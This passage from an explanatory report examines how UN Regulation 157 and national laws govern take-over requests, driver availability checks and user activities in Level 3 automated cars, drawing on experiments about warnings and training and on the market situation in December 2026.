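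If the driver still has not responded, the car starts the minimum risk manoeuvre, no sooner than ten seconds after the request began. It switches on the hazard lights, aims to brake at no more than 4 m/s² and comes to a halt. It will normally stop in its own lane unless the system can change lanes, in which case it may reach the hard shoulder. The driver can take over at any point before the car stops, but after that must restart the engine to use the system again.

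So the car must wait at least ten seconds for the driver, but how much notice the driver gets before a hazard depends on the reason for the request. The table shows this notice, calculated from the regulation's limits for a car that holds its speed.

| Reason for the request | When the car must make it | Notice at 60 km/h | Notice at 130 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known in advance, such as an exit | Early enough to wait ten seconds and then stop | 201 m (12 s) | 524 m (15 s) |
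| Not known in advance, such as a load falling from a lorry | On detection | 46 m (3 s) with the shortest permitted sensor range | 150 m (4 s) with the shortest permitted sensor range |
| Severe failure, such as loss of the brakes | On detection, and the car may start to stop at once | None guaranteed | None guaranteed |

Many people in the experiments needed more than four seconds, but the regulation relies on the system, not the driver, to avoid the fallen load. The system must avoid any foreseeable and preventable collision, whether or not a take-over request is active, and must brake as hard as necessary when a crash is imminent. A car braking at 5 m/s² from 130 km/h stops in 130 metres, which is within the sensor range.

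In the simulators of Wandtner and of Gold and colleagues, however, a driver who did nothing would have hit the obstacle blocking the lane. A slow response should therefore be less dangerous in a car that meets Regulation 157 than it was in those experiments, though a hasty one may be more dangerous. Once the driver switches the system off, emergency aids such as automatic braking remain, but the car is not allowed to switch itself to a Level 2 mode. At most, it may fade out its steering corrections, so drivers get little help during the unsteady first half minute that Merat and colleagues measured.

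### The rules and the three accounts

The regulation doesn't refer to theories of attention, but each of its main rules suits one account of the user better than the others.

| Rule | Account it fits | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Activities on the car's own displays stop at the request | Two tasks at once | Phones, laptops and books |
| The car waits at least ten seconds before it begins to stop | One task and then a switch | People who spend the ten seconds finishing an e-mail |
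| The request escalates within four seconds | Going back and forth | People who look up and then return to the phone |
| Gripping the wheel ends the automation only if the driver is attentive | Going back and forth | Drivers who press the off button instead |
| The car checks belt, seat and signs of wakefulness | None of the three, since it tests receptivity | What the driver is holding, and how absorbing it is |

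The display rule removes a competing task when the driver needs their eyes and hands. In Wandtner's simulator, though, switching off the typing task made little difference to crashes.

The rule's larger weakness is that it covers only "on-board displays", so it stops a film on the dashboard but not one on a phone. Holding a device delays a take-over by several times as much as looking at a fixed screen does, so the regulation leaves out the most harmful activity. Carmakers can offer a good built-in screen in the hope that people will put their phones away. The rule can also interrupt an activity mid-sentence, before the user reaches a natural breakpoint.

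The rule about gripping the wheel is aimed at drivers who take control almost as soon as they look up, as many of Ch and colleagues' texters did. Under the regulation, the car counts drivers as attentive if they look mainly at the road ahead or the mirrors, or if their head movements show that they have turned their attention to driving. The manufacturer decides how to confirm this, so the rule sets no minimum time for looking. A driver who presses the off button on the wheel doesn't have to pass the test.

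### Checking that somebody is there

The regulation addresses sleep through its availability check. The car issues a take-over request if the driver leaves the seat for more than a second or unbuckles the belt. It must also detect at least two signs of availability in every 30 seconds, such as blinking, a conscious movement of the head or body, or use of a control that only the driver can reach. If it can't, it warns the driver for at most 15 seconds before issuing a take-over request.

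Suppose a driver falls asleep just after the car has confirmed both signs. At the longest intervals allowed, the car would warn the driver after 30 seconds and issue the take-over request after 45. It could begin to stop after 55 seconds, having travelled about two kilometres at 130 km/h. The car drives itself throughout, so the sleeper is in danger only if something fails in the same minute. A carmaker may also set shorter intervals.

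The check is much less informative when the driver is awake, because someone deep in a phone game still blinks, moves and sits upright, and so counts as available. The regulation does require the car to detect whether the driver is in "an appropriate driving position". That might have detected the problem with the student on the Aachen test track whose foot couldn't reach the accelerator, but the regulation has no test for a laptop on the driver's lap.

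Silent failures remain the hardest case, because a car can issue a take-over request only for a failure it detects. The 2023 text closes one gap by requiring the system to respond to any collision that a careful driver would notice, and to issue a request. This requirement is directly relevant to the warning in Mercedes's British manual.

### What the law lets the user do

Regulation 157 governs how carmakers build the car and leaves the driver's behaviour to national law. Countries that have passed such laws differ most on handheld phone use.

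Since 2017, Germany's Road Traffic Act has allowed drivers to turn away from the traffic and the controls while a Level 3 system drives. They must stay alert enough to take over without delay, either when the system asks or when it is obvious that the system can no longer cope. The act does not list permitted activities, so drivers have to judge for themselves whether playing a game on a phone, for example, leaves them alert enough.

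A 2022 change to Britain's Highway Code lets users of self-driving vehicles watch unrelated content on the car's built-in screen but does not let them use a handheld phone. The permission applies only to vehicles on an official list, described in the Vehicle Certification Agency's *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles*. This closely matches the UN rule, since users may view unrelated content only on a screen that the car can switch off.

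Since April 2020, Japan's amended Road Traffic Act has, by contrast, allowed drivers to use a handheld phone or watch a screen while the system drives, provided that they can take over at once. Given the evidence about held devices, the British rule is safer, but it is harder to enforce because a camera that checks for blinking may not recognise a phone.

China has concentrated on the car. Its industry ministry published the standard GB 44721-2026 on 4 August 2026. The standard is due to take effect on 1 July 2027 and is mandatory for Level 3 and Level 4 systems other than automated parking. According to *L3级自动驾驶系统须配驾驶人接管监测*, a report in the newspaper Beijing Business Today (蔺, 2026), a system must be at least as safe as a competent, attentive driver, and a Level 3 system must also monitor whether the driver is able to take over.

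The wording seems to require more than a check for blinking, since a person can be awake and still unable to take over quickly. How much more it requires depends on the technical tests, which the report doesn't describe. Manufacturers will also have to explain the system's limits and the user's changing role in the manual, on their websites and on the car's displays. Independent laboratories will test the cars on tracks, on roads and in simulation.

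### The UN rules of 2026

In June 2026 the UN's forum for vehicle rules adopted two broader texts on automated driving, a global technical regulation and a draft that will become UN Regulation 185. Regulation 185 cannot take effect before the end of January 2027, because the notice that the United Nations (2026) issued on 30 July gives the contracting countries six months to object, and the regulation fails if more than a fifth of them do. UN News, in *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), expected both texts to enter into force in about a month, which was too early for Regulation 185. Regulation 157 therefore remains the rule that matters for Level 3 cars in December 2026.

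The new texts cover systems that need a fallback user and systems that don't. *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by AUTOCRYPT, a company that sells vehicle security software, says the system must verify that the fallback user is ready before it hands over control. If no user is available or the user doesn't respond, the car must bring itself to a controlled stop. Regulation 157 already requires a similar readiness check when the driver grips the wheel. If the new rule also applies to drivers who press a button, it would close the gap in the older text.

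The texts set a general standard, that the vehicle be at least as safe as a competent human driver, and leave manufacturers to prove that they meet it through simulation, track tests and road trials. This allows better designs than a fixed list of rules would. It also makes evidence about users more important, because a manufacturer who claims that ten seconds is enough for a driver to take over will have to support the claim with experiments like those in the earlier sections.

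### Warnings ahead of the request

Designers can go beyond the legal minimum by warning drivers earlier that they will need to take over. Wandtner's repeated spoken notice got every driver in one group to stop typing in time, a result few other measures in the literature have matched. Early warning works only when the car can predict the event, so it suits exits and road works but not fallen loads.

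Telling drivers what they will have to do helps much less. In Berger and colleagues' button-pressing experiment, informative cues saved at most 0.05 seconds, though a real driver who learns that the left lane is blocked may gain more from knowing where to look.

Some researchers have tried alerting drivers through other senses. Wang, Luo and colleagues combined a beep with the smell of peppermint in *Exploring the Temporal Design of Olfactory-Auditory Takeover Reminders* (November 2026). Eighteen people sat through 20 minutes of monotonous simulated driving at 90 km/h and then had to deal with a stationary vehicle ahead. The scent came with the beep, about three seconds before it, or not at all. An experimenter released it by hand on a signal from a hidden screen.

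| | Beep only | Scent with the beep | Scent signal 3 s earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usable trials | 12 | 13 | 8 |
| Mean take-over time | 3.78 s | 3.18 s | 2.12 s |
| Collisions | 6 | 7 | 3 |
| People who noticed the scent | 0 | 8 | 2 |

The group given the early scent was quicker, but only two of its eight members remembered smelling it, so the scent is unlikely to explain the difference. Technical faults also eliminated 21 of the 54 planned trials, only two people completed all three versions, and each version used a different scenario. The researchers don't claim that timing had an effect. Of the 33 remaining trials, 16 ended in a collision, although nobody had a phone, a film or anything else to do. A reminder can draw people's attention without giving them the time or skill to avoid a stationary vehicle.

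### Training the driver

Carmakers could also train their customers. Wang, Wang and colleagues report in *Enhancing Novice Drivers' Takeover Behavior in Conditional Automated Driving* that China's public security ministry issued guidelines in 2025 requiring manufacturers to train users of Level 2 and Level 3 systems. They also report that training about the driver's responsibility has shortened take-overs more than training about what the system can't do.

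In their own experiment, at the Guangzhou campus of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, they split 48 drivers who had held a licence for less than a year into three groups of 16. The baseline group learned only how to operate the system. A second group also learned about its limits, studied crashes and was taught who is legally responsible. The third group had the same lessons as the second, then rehearsed four take-overs in the simulator, with feedback after each. Everyone then did sums or a memory task on a screen in a simulated Level 3 car, and had to take over four times, with six or ten seconds' notice, before road works or dense fog.

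| Difference from the baseline group | Lessons only | Lessons and practice |
|---|---|---|
| Take-over time | 0.85 s shorter | 0.82 s shorter |
| Time spent looking at the road before the request | 10.7 points more | 13.1 points more |
| Time spent looking at the task screen before the request | 14.6 points less | 22.8 points less |
| Average distance from the lane centre | No reliable difference | 0.11 m less |

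A gain of 0.8 seconds saves about 27 metres at 120 km/h and would cancel most of the delay from holding a phone. Wang and colleagues attribute the improvement to skill in the procedure, since the groups trusted the car equally. Greater attention to the road seems a better explanation, because practice made people no faster than lessons alone, and both trained groups had watched the road more before the request. The group that had practised also got less of its task done.

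So the training seems to have worked largely by persuading people to monitor. The instructions also encouraged monitoring, because they told participants to "supervise and operate" the car, which a Level 3 user does not have to do. An owner who wants to read for half an hour may not keep up a habit that takes time away from reading. The test also took place on the same visit as the training, so it doesn't show whether the effect lasts until an owner's first real take-over request, months later.

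### The argument for skipping Level 3

Opponents of Level 3 object to the driver's role itself. They argue that a person who is allowed to stop watching will lose track of the traffic. Take-over requests will come when the system cannot handle the situation, often because it is difficult, so the car will rely on drivers most when they are least prepared. In the opponents' view, carmakers should either keep the driver watching, as at Level 2, or build a car that never needs the driver, as at Level 4.

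Google let its employees use an experimental motorway system in 2012 and 2013, found them playing with phones and in one case asleep, and turned to cars that never hand over to a person. Ford said in 2017 that it would skip Level 3 after its test engineers had dozed off at the wheel. In both cases, the people were supposed to be watching, so the cases count against Level 2 at least as much as against Level 3.

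The FIA, the international motoring federation, is more cautious. Its statement *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) welcomed the new UN rules but warned that the demands on "users who are expected to supervise these systems should not be underestimated". It also wants the law to keep responsibility away from the user while the system is driving. But the statement describes the fallback user as a supervisor, as the Guangzhou instructions did, although the standard releases that user from supervising. If a motoring federation and a university laboratory make this mistake, ordinary owners will probably make it too, or will make the opposite mistake at Level 2 and assume they don't have to supervise.

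The best reply to critics of Level 3 is that the alternative, Level 2, requires drivers to notice the system's mistakes without any signal. The operator in Tempe failed to do this, and a pedestrian was killed. In the experiment by Gallouin and colleagues, people who played a word game and received a take-over request crashed much less often than people who watched the road without one. This advantage depends on the system recognising the hazard, which the critics doubt, and the game was on a fixed screen. Still, the result is a serious problem for the view that stopping at Level 2 is the careful choice.

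Going straight to Level 4 is harder to argue against. A car that can always bring itself to a safe stop has little need of a fallback user, so its owner could sleep. Regulation 157 goes part of the way, but the user is still needed in two cases: a severe failure, after which the car may no longer meet the requirements, and a stop in a live lane, which endangers everyone behind. The dispute depends on whether a sleepy or distracted person would make those few cases safer. Nobody has tested this, since the experiments compare one kind of user with another rather than a poor take-over with a stop in lane.

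### Cars on sale in December 2026

Carmakers have mostly left Level 3 for now, citing commercial reasons. In *Level 3 highly automated driving available in the new BMW 7 Series*, the BMW Group had promoted its system, which worked on motorways at up to 60 km/h, as improving both comfort and safety. When BMW dropped the system, it cited low demand and limited benefit to customers, heise online reports. According to S&P Global (2026), BMW's head of development, Joachim Post, said in March that demand was too weak for a profit, but that BMW would return to Level 3 if a business case appeared.

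Mercedes won approval for Drive Pilot in December 2021 and later raised its top speed in Germany to 95 km/h. electrive's *Following Mercedes, BMW also abandons Level 3 automated driving* (2026) reports that the revised S-Class has a Level 2 system instead. S&P Global also expected the EQS to lose Drive Pilot during 2026. However, Mercedes representatives told WardsAuto that engineers were now working on a Level 3 system for speeds up to 130 km/h, the maximum Regulation 157 allows, and on a driverless Level 4 car already on trial in Abu Dhabi. Stellantis, the owner of Peugeot and Fiat, shelved its own Level 3 programme in 2025.

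These were the only models with Level 3 in Germany, so buyers there can probably no longer order one, apart from any remaining EQS. In China, two Level 3 models received conditional permission in 2025. Ji Xuehong, who studies the car industry at North China University of Technology, told Beijing Business Today that he expected Level 3 to reach large numbers between the second half of 2026 and the end of 2027.

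Investment in Europe has moved to Level 2. Ashby (2026) reports in *Mercedes-Benz wins German approval for point-to-point assisted driving* that on 20 November Mercedes received German approval for a system that steers through city traffic, turns at junctions and stops at traffic lights. The driver remains responsible. Selected customers in Stuttgart and Munich can use it from December 2026, and a general launch in Germany should follow in the first half of 2027. BMW's equivalent is certified for 60 countries, according to electrive.

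Safety rules probably contributed to the weak demand for Level 3. S&P Global describes an expensive option that worked on few roads and regularly switched itself off, requiring the driver to take over each time. Limiting Level 3 to low speeds, good weather and separated motorways makes it easier to approve, but also leaves drivers little time to read.

Crash data are also scarce because there are few Level 3 cars. No regulator seems to have published a crash rate for privately owned ones. Since 2021, the United States has required manufacturers to report crashes that involve automation, but the reports don't include the distance driven, which is needed to calculate a rate. Cars approved under Regulation 157 carry a recorder that stores the time of every take-over request, switch-off, minimum risk manoeuvre and detected collision. These records could show how long owners take to respond on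 the road, but not what they were doing. National law determines who may read them.

Even a crash-free record would prove little at this scale. If 1,000 cars each drove 2,000 kilometres at Level 3 in a year without a crash, the usual statistical rule, which divides three by the total distance, would rule out only rates above one crash in about 670,000 kilometres. Drivers on motorways have injury crashes far less often than that.
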